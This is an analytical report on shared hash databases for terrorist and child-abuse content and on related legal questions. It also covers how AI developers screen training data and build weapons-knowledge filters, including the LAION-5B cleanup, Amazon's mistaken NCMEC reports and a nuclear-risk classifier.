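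These conditions have changed what some companies do. GIFCT reports that six platforms it advised in 2025 made a public commitment to human rights and three published their first transparency report. But a member's transparency report only has to give the overall number of removals, not how many began with a match to GIFCT's database. The database's information-sharing agreement and code of conduct govern how members handle the hashes, not what they do about a match.

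Until late 2026, an Independent Advisory Committee advised GIFCT's board. Its duties included an annual report on GIFCT's priorities and performance (GIFCT, 2026). GIFCT's rules called for a majority from civil society, a chair from outside government, and government members only from countries in the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of states that promise to protect rights online. The board periodically reviewed the committee's membership, so the companies had a say in who advised them.

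The GIFCT Independent Advisory Committee had little power of its own. In March 2025 it wrote that GIFCT and its board could ignore its advice as long as they explained why. That requirement gave the committee some influence, but it could not order a review of a disputed hash. It then had ten members from civil society and ten from governments and international organisations, just short of the civil society majority. It had made 31 recommendations for 2024 and credited GIFCT with progress on many of them, including new bylaws that allowed the board to expand.

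GIFCT and its board announced on 2 October 2026 that they would change this arrangement, and on 18 November they introduced a new Independent Advisory Council, as listed in GIFCT's *News*. GIFCT describes the new model as more flexible, integrated and expertise-based. Flexibility could help if it brings in, for example, a Colombian lawyer when members disagree about Colombian satire. It could also make the council easier to ignore than a standing committee that must deliver an annual report. Much depends on whether council members may examine entries and publish their findings without the board's consent.

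### What outsiders can inspect

GIFCT publishes its inclusion criteria, accounts and list of members, as well as the number of hashes, the share with each label and the number for each attack. But outsiders cannot look up an entry, find out which company added it, or learn how many lawful posts it has matched.

Douek notes that after the Christchurch attack, GIFCT's members announced that they had added more than 800 hashes of the attacker's video, but nobody else could tell whether some of the hashes came from news reports that had used a few seconds of it. She also objects to measuring success by the number of hashes, because this rewards companies for adding entries and gives them no reason to check whether the entries are correct.

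In 2020 civil society groups made a broader complaint in an open letter to Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Twitter. In the version on the website of APC, an international network of digital rights groups, they asked for more openness about GIFCT's membership, activities and relationship with governments. GIFCT has since become much more open about its membership and activities. Government influence is harder to document, because an official can phone a company to request that it add a hash, and the company can add it under its own name.

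Some secrecy is justified. If GIFCT let anyone test files against the database, a propagandist could keep editing a video until it no longer matched. Publishing the hashes of abuse images would be worse, because attackers can recover information about the images from them. An outside auditor could avoid both problems by examining a sample under a duty of confidentiality and publishing only the error rate. NCMEC has paid for an audit of this kind.

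However, an audit can only assess what the auditor is allowed to see. Douek points to the Global Network Initiative, an alliance that Google, Yahoo and others helped to create in 2008 after scandals over their conduct in China. Its human rights audits of member companies did not reveal how much user data some of them were giving the US government, which the public learned from Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group and founding member, resigned in protest.

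### The argument that shared lists create cartels

Douek uses the term "content cartels" for companies that cooperate to remove material or users "without adequate oversight". Unlike ordinary cartels, which fix prices in secret, these companies advertise their cooperation, and governments often praise them for it. She worries that a few companies will decide what people may say on many services, and that nobody affected will be able to contest the decision.

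If one company wrongly classifies a documentary as propaganda and removes it, the filmmaker can appeal to that company or post the film elsewhere. If the company also adds the film's hash to a shared database, a dozen sites may remove it, and the filmmaker then has to appeal to each one. Observers might also assume that a dozen companies had independently judged the film to be propaganda, when the others had only copied the first company's decision.

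Large companies also gain power over small ones, because they find most of the material and have the staff to classify it. Douek is particularly critical of letting large companies decide what counts as glorifying terrorism, a category she calls notoriously vague. Most of the hashes in GIFCT's database carry that label. She would reserve joint lists for material that is illegal and fairly easy to define, and have each company justify its own decisions about lawful but contested speech. By that standard, the abuse lists are acceptable with proper oversight, but much of GIFCT's database is doubtful.

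GIFCT answers that each member decides independently what to do after finding a match, and that adding a hash does not automatically remove anything from another member's service. If members do behave this way, the database is less like a cartel and more like a source of tips, which is what large companies have called it. Those companies employ thousands of moderators who can follow up on the tips.

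The answer is less convincing for a company with one moderator. Suppose a small file-sharing service gets M matches a day, its moderator can review c of them, and a share w of the matches concerns files that should stay online. If the company automatically removes everything the moderator has no time for, the number of wrongful removals a day is

(M − c) × w.

If the company gets 1,000 matches a day, 2% of them wrong, and can review only 200, removing the other 800 files without review means wrongly removing 16 a day. Leaving those 800 online means keeping up 784 files that it ought to remove. GIFCT would allow either choice, but the company would need more staff to make the individual judgements that GIFCT's answer relies on.

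One person was running the text-sharing site JustPaste.it when it joined GIFCT, and he found it hard to moderate posts in Arabic. Douek concludes from the site's experience that most small companies will be unable to check each match, even though the rules allow it. In practice, then, they have to accept the large companies' classifications or do without the database. GIFCT could find out how often members accept classifications unchecked by asking them what share of matches a person reviews, but it has not published such a figure.

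Douek would keep shared lists but have a successful appeal on one service lead to a correction in the common database, so that the user does not have to win the same appeal on every service. This would especially help users of small services with no proper appeals process. She also praises the internet company Cloudflare for letting customers adjust its CSAM-matching tool. GIFCT could similarly let a small company act automatically only on entries that several members have independently confirmed.

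### Pressure to add other kinds of content

A matching program works the same way whatever is on the list. Farid has warned that anyone could misuse this kind of technology, so he has tried to control its distribution. In 2016, before the terrorist-content database existed, a technology company executive predicted that governments "would all come knocking" once they heard about it.

Douek lists later calls to extend similar cooperation beyond terrorism to foreign influence campaigns, deepfakes and hate speech. Several of these calls cite the earlier databases as a model. In each case, supporters start with a serious harm and promise narrow limits. Douek uses the legal scholar Danielle Citron's phrase "censorship creep" to describe how a tool built for one kind of material comes to be used for others. Expansion is sometimes justified. The original UN-based rule did not cover the Christchurch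 video, and few people would want GIFCT to have kept to that rule. But the same companies decided whether to make an exception, how broad it should be and whether to make it permanent.

### Apple's plan to match photographs on the phone

The best-known dispute over expansion concerned a system that Apple announced on 5 August 2021 but never launched. iPhones in the United States would have checked photographs against a list of known CSAM before uploading them to iCloud, Apple's online storage service. Other companies checked files after they arrived on their servers. Apple wanted the phone to do part of the checking so that the company would learn nothing about most people's pictures.

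For each photograph, the phone would compute a NeuralHash and compare it with an encrypted copy of the list. The cryptography would hide the result from the phone and its owner. The phone would attach to each upload an encrypted voucher containing a small version of the picture. Apple could open the vouchers for matching pictures only after an account had about 30 matches. An employee would then look at those pictures and, if they were CSAM, close the account and report it to NCMEC.

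Apple used mathematics to enforce the limit of 30. Each matching voucher gave Apple one point on a secret curve that contained the key to the pictures. The highest power in the curve's equation was 29, so it took 30 points to determine the curve, just as it takes two to determine a straight line. With 29 points, Apple could not have told which of countless possible curves was the right one.

Apple chose this number to keep the chance of wrongly flagging an account below one in a trillion per year. It had found three false matches in a test on 100 million photographs, but assumed a much worse rate of one in a million. If an account has N photographs, each with a probability p of a false match, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least 30 false matches is approximately

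P = Σ e^(−λ) λᵏ / k!, summed over k = 30, 31, 32 …, where λ = N × p.

At Apple's assumed rate, someone with a million photographs would have one false match on average and a chance of about 10⁻³³ of reaching the threshold of 30 matches. The chance would reach one in a trillion only if the library held nearly six million photographs. A long series of almost identical pictures could break the assumption of independence, but the margin for error is large. The drawback was that someone with 29 known abuse images would go unnoticed, whereas a company that checks files on its servers can act on a single match.

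Wrong entries were a separate danger. If a government secretly added 30 pictures that circulate among dissidents, the software would correctly identify people who had them. To prevent any single government from adding an entry on its own, Apple promised to use only hashes supplied by at least two child-protection organisations in separate jurisdictions that were not controlled by the same government. Apple also planned to publish a fingerprint of the whole list so that users could check that every phone had the same list.

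The two-jurisdiction rule is a good one, but it works only if each organisation judges the picture separately. Child-protection bodies exchange hashes, so one could copy another's entry, and the hash would then appear on both lists although only one organisation had seen the picture. Two allied governments could also press for the same hash to be added. Apple's own reviewers were supposed to catch anything that got through, so users still had to rely on Apple.

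Apple said it would refuse any government that asked it to look for other material. More than 90 civil society groups urged it to drop the plan anyway. They argued that once the software was on the phone, a government could pass a law requiring a longer list, and Apple could then keep its promise only by breaking the law or leaving the country. In October 2021, 14 computer security researchers, including several founders of modern cryptography, argued in *Bugs in Our Pockets* that although Apple had limited matching to photographs being uploaded to iCloud, a software update could extend the search to everything on the device.

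Apple's supporters could fairly reply that checking pictures on a server gives a company more access to them than checking on a phone does. A company that holds the keys to its customers' files can search them for anything, and a government can demand that it do so. Critics answered that people can choose what to give to a server, while a phone holds everything. The disagreement is about whether Apple could have kept to its limits under pressure, which cryptography cannot guarantee.

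Technical problems added to the doubts. Within two weeks of the announcement, outsiders had extracted NeuralHash from Apple's software and produced two different pictures with the same hash. Apple had planned a second check on its servers to catch such false matches, so this alone would not have defeated the system. Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. In 2023 an Apple executive defended the decision with much the same argument as the critics, that searching for one type of content would open the door to mass surveillance. In 2024 people whose childhood abuse images had circulated on iCloud sued Apple for failing to deploy the system.

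### From files to accounts

Hashes identify files, but companies increasingly want to warn one another about people. An adult who approaches children in a game and then moves the conversation to a messaging service may never send an image that is already in a hash database. The Tech Coalition began piloting a program called Lantern in 2023 to let companies share information about such cases. The Tech Coalition's *2025 Transparency report* describes the signals companies exchange as account information, web addresses and indicators of behaviour.

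By the end of 2025, companies had shared more than two million signals through Lantern and used them to take more than 350,000 actions. In 2025, these included actions against 31,504 accounts, 27,646 pieces of content and 17,778 web addresses. The program therefore seems to find much that single companies miss, but the totals don't show how many signals were wrong. A signal that leads to no action is not necessarily a failure, because the person it describes may not use the other services.

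A mistaken signal may do more harm than a mistaken hash. When a file matches a hash, a moderator can look at the file. But a company told that someone with a certain username groomed a child on another platform may see only an ordinary account on its own. The username could belong to a different person, or a criminal could have taken over the account. If the company closes it without further evidence, the owner may lose years of messages and photographs over conduct that nobody at the company has seen.

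GIFCT is also moving toward wider sharing, and its group for members' investigators wanted any such sharing to come with safeguards and consultation with human rights experts. Sharing account details would still be hard to reconcile with the founders' 2016 promise to exchange no personal information.

The Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* (2025) describes a discussion of these risks among the Initiative's members and invited experts, who suggested limiting what companies share and store, preventing them from downloading whole databases, and requiring a person to review the riskiest signals. They also noted that small platforms have less capacity for these reviews. The problem small companies have with GIFCT's hashes would therefore be worse with signals, which take longer to investigate.

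### Legal duties in Britain and the European Union

Sharing began as a voluntary practice, but British law now makes hash matching close to compulsory for many services. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires companies to take proportionate steps against illegal content, and the regulator, Ofcom, publishes codes of steps that satisfy the law. The first codes on illegal content took effect in March 2025. A company may choose another method but must then show that the method meets its legal duties. Ofcom can fine companies up to £18 million or 10% of their worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

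Ofcom's codes recommend hash matching for CSAM on services with more than seven million monthly British users and a medium or high risk of such images. They also recommend it for high-risk services with more than 700,000 users and for high-risk file-sharing services of any size. Ofcom expects whoever runs the hash list to check items before adding them and to remove wrong entries. It also expects companies to have people review a suitable share of the matches. In June 2025, Ofcom proposed extending hash matching to terrorist content and to intimate images shared without consent.

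It makes sense to include even the smallest file-sharing services, because people who trade abuse images use them heavily. Some of the services that Ofcom investigated installed hash matching, and others blocked British visitors. The cartel argument is stronger for a small company, which has little free choice about following a shared list if the regulator may fine it for having no equivalent.

The codes do not cover private messages. The Act lets Ofcom order a company to use approved technology to find CSAM in them, but ministers said in 2023 that Ofcom would do so only when suitable technology existed. For terrorist content, Ofcom can make such orders only for material that users share publicly.

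The European Union has not made hash matching for CSAM a general duty, and messaging companies do it voluntarily under the privacy exemption that lasts until April 2028. In 2022 the European Commission proposed letting authorities order companies to detect abuse material, including in encrypted messages. Governments argued over this for three years, and the position they agreed in November 2025 left out compulsory detection. EU law on terrorist content requires a company to remove an item within an hour of receiving an official order, but it expressly bars authorities from requiring automated tools.

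### Why American companies search voluntarily

In the United States, a law requiring companies to search their customers' private files could help guilty defendants get evidence excluded. The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches by the government and usually requires a warrant to search private papers or messages, but it does not restrict a private company acting for its own reasons. If such a company finds CSAM and reports it, prosecutors can normally use what it found. But a company that the law required to search might count as an agent of the government, and a judge could then exclude the evidence.

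To decide whether a company searched privately or on the government's behalf, courts generally ask whether the government knew of and encouraged the search, and whether the company meant to help the police or to serve its own interests. Companies have their own reasons to keep abuse images off their services, such as protecting users and keeping advertisers. Under federal law, the reporting rules do not require companies to monitor users or search for CSAM, which also supports treating their searches as private.

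Strong government encouragement could have the same legal effect as an order. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court considered federal rules that required private railways to give workers some drug and alcohol tests and allowed them to give others. The Court applied the Fourth Amendment even to the optional tests, because the government had removed legal obstacles to testing and made clear that it wanted the results. A law that threatened companies with ruinous lawsuits unless they scanned private files might well fail for the same reason.

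NCMEC's position is especially delicate because a federal appeals court has held, largely on the basis of its statutory duties, that it counts as part of the government. In that case, *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software had matched one of four images attached to an email, and AOL sent the email to NCMEC without opening it. An NCMEC analyst opened it and looked at all four images. The court held that opening the email was a search. The prosecution survived because a court later found that the investigators had acted in good faith.

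The decision gives NCMEC a reason to offer hashes without requiring companies to use them. If NCMEC ordered a company to scan files against its list, a defendant could argue that the government had carried out the search. The duties that make NCMEC more accountable than an industry group therefore also limit how far it can direct companies.

Courts also disagree about whether police need a warrant to open a matched file that the company hasn't opened. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google had reported four attachments because their hashes matched, and an officer looked at them without a warrant. An appeals court ruled this unconstitutional because no Google employee had looked at the files in that report. Two other appeals courts had previously allowed police to open files after a hash match, reasoning that the match made their contents almost certain. That reasoning depends on accurate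 matching and an accurate list, so a high rate of wrong entries would weaken prosecutions as well as harm users.

These limits mostly concern private files. The Take It Down Act of 2025 requires public platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. People have little expectation of privacy in what they post publicly, so a rule about filtering public web pages out of AI training data would raise little difficulty under the Fourth Amendment. The First Amendment is the greater obstacle for terrorist propaganda, because much of it is lawful in the United States and officials may not coerce companies into suppressing lawful speech.

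### The risks of not matching

Most of these objections concern the risks of companies sharing lists. One participant in the Global Network Initiative's discussion thought the risks to human rights were probably greater if companies did not use such tools at all, especially where children's safety and the prevention of violence were at stake. Nobody has measured both sets of risks, and they fall on different people.

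The argument for hash matching is strong for abuse images. A person who was photographed being abused at age six has a right to privacy too, and every new copy violates it. Hash matching can remove those copies without anyone looking at them again, and the list contains very little that anyone could lawfully post. A wrong match can still be disastrous for the person accused, but better review can prevent much of that harm while the list stays in use.

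For terrorist content, the comparison depends on what a company would do without the database. A large platform could write its own list and employ people to check it. Before GIFCT helped JustPaste.it, one of the site's options was to remove everything in Arabic.

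## Screening AI training data with abuse hash lists

Since 2023, researchers and AI developers have also used abuse hash lists to check AI training images. Developers collect billions of these images from the web, and a few show child sexual abuse. Hash lists can find known abuse images even in collections this large. But when Amazon screened its training data this way in 2025, it sent NCMEC more than a million reports that nobody could act on, almost all of them mistaken.

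### How researchers searched LAION-5B

LAION, a German nonprofit, compiled LAION-5B, a public dataset of about 5.8 billion links to pictures on the web. Developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. Each entry has a link, a caption, the picture's dimensions and a score for how likely the picture is to be "unsafe", which mostly means sexual. The dataset doesn't include the pictures themselves, so developers have to download them from the links to train a model.

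In *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, Hendrix (2023) interviewed David Thiel, who searched LAION's dataset for abuse images at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied harmful uses of technology. LAION had tried to filter out such images by using software to compare each picture with a list of unwanted terms. Thiel thought some of the terms made little sense, such as "underaged", a legal concept that an image model doesn't really learn. He believed LAION could have removed every known abuse image if it had consulted a child-protection organisation while assembling the dataset.

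404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023) explains that US law prohibits most institutions from viewing child sexual abuse material, so Thiel's team could not check the pictures by eye. Instead, the team sent links to Microsoft's PhotoDNA service, which fetched each picture and checked it against known abuse images. At the service's default limit of five links a second, checking the whole dataset would have taken about 37 years, so the team had to narrow the search.

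Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, combined PhotoDNA with three other methods. The team first used PhotoDNA to check pictures with high unsafe scores and passed any matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose analysts could lawfully view them. It then used numerical descriptions that LAION had computed for every picture to find others with subjects similar to the confirmed matches, and sent those links to PhotoDNA too. The analysts' confirmation mattered because a single false match would have led this second search to unrelated, harmless pictures.

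PhotoDNA found 27 matches in one part of the dataset, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*. The search for similar pictures produced another 2,773 candidates, of which about 1,954 were still online. PhotoDNA matched 88 of these, or about one in 22. The 88 matches included only 43 different images, some of which appeared up to eight times. Repetition matters because a model is more likely to reproduce a picture that appears often in its training data.

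To look for abuse images not yet on any list, the team ran a classifier from Thorn on pictures that PhotoDNA had not matched, and sent the highest-scoring links to the Canadian analysts. It also found exact copies of known images without downloading any pictures, by comparing cryptographic hashes from NCMEC with those in the dataset's own records. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the team never viewed abuse images and reported the links it found to both child-protection bodies.

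The team found 3,226 suspected abuse images, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. Both figures are probably too low. About 30% of the links the team checked no longer worked, although the images may still have been online when developers trained their models. The hash lists were also incomplete, and the unsafe scores that guided the search were not very accurate. Thiel told Hendrix his gut feeling was that the true number could be two to five times what he had found.

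### Removing the links without publishing them

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published the study. It complained that it had learned of the findings from a journalist only a day earlier. Security researchers normally warn those responsible for a faulty system before announcing the fault, to give them time to fix it. The complaint seems reasonable, since many people had copies of the dataset and could learn from the publicity what was in it.

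Releasing a cleaned version of LAION-5B took more than deleting the links. The sites that hosted the dataset kept a record of every change, so deleting a few thousand links would have created a public list of links to abuse images. Anyone with an old copy could have made the same list by comparing it with the cleaned version. Thiel had expected removing the links to solve the problem, but came to think the dataset needed much more drastic changes.

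LAION made the cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with the IWF and the Canadian Centre (LAION, 2024). It had computed cryptographic hashes of the pictures in early 2023 to detect whether anyone had replaced the picture behind a link. It compared these hashes with the hash lists and deleted the matching entries without opening any of the links.

| Source of the list | Hashes supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
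|---|---|---|
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
| IWF | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Stanford Internet Observatory | 3,114 | 1,714 |

LAION removed 2,236 links. The matches in the table add up to more than that, presumably because some links matched more than one list. Stanford's list was tiny but unsurprisingly produced the most matches, because it came from a search of this same dataset. The IWF's list was about 700 times as long and produced 18 matches, so a list's length is evidently a poor guide to how much it will find in a particular collection.

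LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound on the links to abuse images known to the two child-protection bodies, because many of the links were probably dead. But the true number could be higher, because cryptographic hashes miss resized or resaved copies.

LAION also deleted about 65 million other entries, which had unsafe scores above 0.95 and suspicious words in their text. Anyone who compared the old and new versions would therefore get a list of deleted links in which only about one in 29,000 had matched an abuse hash. A second version leaves out about 176 million entries to remove most sexual material. The two versions lost only 1.1% and 3% of the original dataset.

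These broader deletions may have removed abuse images that were not on any list, but they can't have caught everything. LAION chose a cutoff of 0.95 because nearly all the matches had higher scores. But Thiel had supplied hashes for 92 suspected images with lower scores. His team had concentrated on high-scoring images, so it would have found relatively few of the low-scoring ones.

The cleaned dataset was also checked only against the lists LAION had in July 2024. The IWF alone has since added hundreds of thousands of items, and some of them may match pictures still in the dataset. LAION can run the check again, but a developer can't delete a picture from a finished model in the same way. Thiel thought most of the harm came from the models. He estimated that people had built thousands of models on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and he knew of none that had been withdrawn because of the study.

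Even a complete hash list might not have stopped these models from producing abuse images. The Stanford study concluded that the abuse images in the dataset probably had some influence, but that the models could also combine what they had learned about sexual activity with what they had learned about children. They could have learned both from lawful pictures. Preventing this would mean excluding far more than known abuse images. Thiel suggested leaving out either explicit material or pictures of children.

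### Amazon's million matches

Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic also check their own training data for abuse material, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*, a reprint of a January 2026 Bloomberg investigation. Google and OpenAI had found possible abuse images and reported them to NCMEC. Anthropic had made no such reports from its training data.

Amazon made far more reports than any of them. In 2025 its software compared billions of files from the public web with hashes of known abuse images, and Amazon removed every match before training. It reported the matches to NCMEC without having a person check them first. This work alone produced 1,098,047 reports in 2025, compared with 64,195 reports of any kind from Amazon and its subsidiaries in 2024.

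Amazon told Bloomberg that it had chosen an "over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing anything, and that this produced many false positives. Its staff later reviewed the matches and confirmed 4,376 as abuse material. Amazon retracted the other 1,093,671 reports, or 99.6% of the total.

The loose threshold did little harm to the training data. If Amazon scanned five billion files, for example, it wrongly discarded about one in 4,600. It is less clear how well the scan protected the model, because Amazon's figures cover only the files that matched and not the abuse images the scan missed.

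The same threshold was far too loose for reporting suspected crimes. For every image that Amazon's staff later confirmed, the company had sent NCMEC about 250 mistaken reports. Amazon could have discarded every match automatically and reported only those that a person had confirmed. At ten seconds per file, reviewing all the matches would have taken about 3,050 hours, or less than two years' work for one person. Reviewers would have had to look at the 4,376 abuse images, which a company can avoid if it only removes matches, but Amazon's staff had to look at them anyway when they reviewed the reports afterwards.

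### Reports without a source

A social network that reports an image can usually identify the account that posted it. A company scanning training data has no account to report, so the most useful information it can provide is the web address where it found the image. NCMEC can use the address to ask the host to remove the image, and investigators may be able to find out who posted it. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts more than 172,000 removal notices that year, with the content coming down after an average of 2.6 days.

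Amazon's reports had no web addresses. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* adds that, according to NCMEC, they also left out the files and their hashes. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026) reports that NCMEC told Congress none of the 1.1 million reports was actionable. An Amazon representative had told NCMEC that the company intentionally designed its systems not to collect or retain information about the content or the associated user. Amazon kept the pictures out of its own models but gave NCMEC no way to get them off the web, where other developers could still collect them.

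US law does not specify what a report of abuse material must include. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon said that when it set up the reporting channel in 2024, it told NCMEC that the reports would contain too little information to act on because the data came from third parties. Amazon said it used a separate channel so that these reports would not interfere with its more useful ones.

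This defence is only partly convincing. A separate channel was sensible, and NCMEC could hardly have been surprised that the sources were missing. But NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it had learned about the high rate of false positives only in January 2026, after receiving the reports for a year. Amazon (2026) also said in its letter to the Senate that it had since identified web addresses for confirmed images, where available, and given them to NCMEC, so at least some of the sources could be recovered.

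Other developers had included useful details from the start, though they had far fewer matches to report. An NCMEC official told Bloomberg that the other companies had together made just "a handful of reports" from training data, but NCMEC later counted more than 12,000 such reports from them for 2025, about 1% of Amazon's total.

Amazon helps fund NCMEC and has a seat on its board, but NCMEC publicly criticised the company. Senator Charles Grassley, who chairs the Judiciary Committee, opened an inquiry in April 2026 into reporting by Amazon and seven other companies. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026), by August Amazon had people reviewing matches before reporting them, and its reports now included the source address, the file name and the file itself.

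### How the reports became a flood of AI-generated images

Amazon made 380,000, or 78%, of the 485,000 reports of AI-related abuse material that NCMEC received in the first half of 2025, and it says that none of its reports involved AI-generated images. Until Bloomberg's investigation, much of the public thought they did. In July 2025 the *New York Times* had reported the increase, from 67,000 reports in all of 2024, under a headline saying that AI-generated images of child sexual abuse were flooding the internet.

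The confusion began with a checkbox labelled "Generative AI" on NCMEC's reporting form. According to NCMEC's documentation, companies should tick it if they believe the file contains AI-generated content. Companies also ticked it when a user asked a chatbot for abuse images, when someone uploaded a known image to an AI tool, or when they found an abuse image in training data. Pfefferkorn had interviewed NCMEC and AI companies for a study of AI-generated abuse imagery and knew that the box could mean several things, but she could not tell what Amazon meant by it.

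The newspaper ran a correction the next day, saying the total also included attempts to create such images. As Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* points out, the correction still did not explain that most of the reports came from checking training data. The press release for a Senate bill on keeping abuse images out of AI models cited the newspaper's article as evidence that AI-generated material was proliferating.

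In March 2026 NCMEC published a breakdown of the AI-related reports it received in 2025. The figures below are rounded down and add up to slightly less than NCMEC's total of 1.5 million.

| What the reports concerned | Number |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scan of training data | 1,100,000 |
| Users altering abuse files with AI tools, without text prompts | 145,000 |
| Some link to AI, but too little information to say what | 133,000 |
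| Users uploading images with text prompts to try to generate abuse material | 30,000 |
| Abuse material that other companies found in training data | 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated abuse material | 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as grooming by chat | 3,000 |

When Pfefferkorn learned what Amazon's reports were, she concluded that reports of AI-generated abuse material were very rare, which she called really good news. The later breakdown is less reassuring because, although only about 7,000 reports involved users generating or possessing such material, another 175,000 involved people altering abuse files with AI or trying to generate new ones. Even without Amazon's reports, the 2025 total was about six times the 2024 total.

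Pfefferkorn blamed both Amazon and NCMEC. Amazon could have explained in a few sentences what it was scanning and how loosely it was matching, and NCMEC had known for about a year that companies used the checkbox in different ways. The form also had no specific field for matches from PhotoDNA or any other perceptual hash. NCMEC told her it had begun a multi-year upgrade to allow more detailed reports, but that companies would still largely decide what to put in them.

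## Choosing which part of a weapons-knowledge filter to share

AI developers can check training images against hash lists because child-protection bodies have spent years compiling them. There seems to be no comparable list of weapons documents, so developers have built their text filters from keyword lists, classifiers and written rules. A developer could share any of these parts with others. Some would be of little use to anyone trying to build a weapon, but others would lead that person straight to the text the filter removes.

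### What existing filters remove

*Deep Ignorance* describes the best-documented filter. O'Brien and colleagues used the biology papers in WMDP as examples of what the filter should remove. They had a language model extract specialised terms from 15,231 of these papers and then check whether each term was relevant to biological risk. After they dropped terms that appeared mostly in ordinary biology papers, 6,178 terms remained.

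A document with fewer than two of these terms goes straight into the training data. If it has two or more, a classifier gives it a score between 0 and 1, which determines whether it stays. Searching for words takes very little computing, and the slower classifier processes only about one document in twelve.

The keyword list rarely misses a relevant document but flags many others. In tests on labelled documents, it caught 98% of the relevant ones, but in the more varied of the two test sets, 56% of the documents it flagged were irrelevant. It is even less precise on the open web, where relevant documents are much rarer. It flagged 8.42% of about 410 million web documents, and the classifier scored only about one in nine of the flagged documents above 0.5.

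O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little. In their main experiments they discarded everything the list flagged or, for some of the text, set the classifier's cut-off at 0.0105, which kept a flagged document only if the classifier rated it almost certainly harmless. They then trained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text and gave them multiple-choice questions about the removed knowledge. The unfiltered model scored 43% and the best filtered one 34%, while guessing would have scored 25%. In a harder version of the test, where the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. The model that scored 34% also did slightly better than the unfiltered one on general tests, so filtering did not obviously harm its general performance.

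The filtering was also hard to undo. It withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of related text, more than ten times what existing safeguards added after training could withstand.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic reported that their filter reduced harmful knowledge by 33%, but this figure needs some explanation. Their filtered model answered 30.8% of the questions correctly and their unfiltered one 33.7%, a difference of only 2.9 percentage points. The 33% is the share of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing that the filter removed:

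(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%.

The same calculation gives 50% for O'Brien and colleagues' best model. The two experiments used different models and covered different subjects, so the comparison is rough. Chen and colleagues also found no significant loss in general knowledge, programming or prose.

OpenAI has published less about its filters. According to its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI removed weapons-related text with safety classifiers and its Moderation API, a service that scores content for several kinds of harm. It reused these filters for gpt-oss, an open-weight model, and also roughly halved the text it took from several biology datasets, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025).

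OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger model stayed below the company's "High" level of biological risk even after OpenAI retrained it on expert biology data to simulate misuse. This result does not isolate the filter's effect, because OpenAI did not compare the model with an otherwise identical one trained without the filter. OpenAI's reuse of the filter does show that a filter built for one model can be used for another, at least within one company.

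Filtering seems to work less well against hacking. In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights it planned to release. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the released model solved 81% of the tasks in Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws, and that a version trained with the material solved 90.5%. The removal doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still solved far more tasks than the previous model, which solved 33.3%.

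The timing of the removal may explain part of this. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, says the new model has the same base as its predecessor and differs mainly in its later training. If so, Moonshot probably did not filter the original pretraining text, and the base model may already have learned some of what the company later left out. The subject matters too. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best against precise facts found in a small share of documents. But exploiting a software flaw also takes general programming skill, which a developer is unlikely to want to remove.

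Some developers have yet to build such a filter. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing duplicates, personal data and sexual or otherwise unsuitable material, but leaves methods for detecting specific harms to future work. Such developers would gain the most from others' work. However, O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the leading developers that mentioned filtering for harmful content had said precisely what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the results.

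### A nuclear classifier built without exchanging secrets

The people who know most about a weapon are often not allowed to explain what a filter should look for. Despite this restriction, Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, built a classifier that monitors users' conversations with Anthropic's Claude models. The classifier does not filter training text, but its builders faced similar limits on what they could share. NNSA could not disclose classified information, and Anthropic had to protect its users' data.

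After NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude for nuclear risks, the agency gave Anthropic a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. NNSA prepared the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could access. Anthropic turned the indicators into a classifier and tested it on hundreds of artificial prompts, some worrying and some benign. NNSA checked whether the scores agreed with the correct labels, Anthropic made changes, and the two repeated the process.

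In preliminary testing, the classifier detected 94.8% of the prompts about weapons and flagged none of the benign ones. Overall accuracy was 96.2%, which implies that about 73% of the test prompts were about weapons. The result on benign prompts matters more because nearly all conversations in real use are harmless, but it rests on few examples. If Anthropic used 300 prompts, about 80 were benign. Finding no false positives among 80 shows only that the true rate is probably below about 4%, which would allow up to about 40,000 false alarms per million harmless conversations about nuclear subjects.

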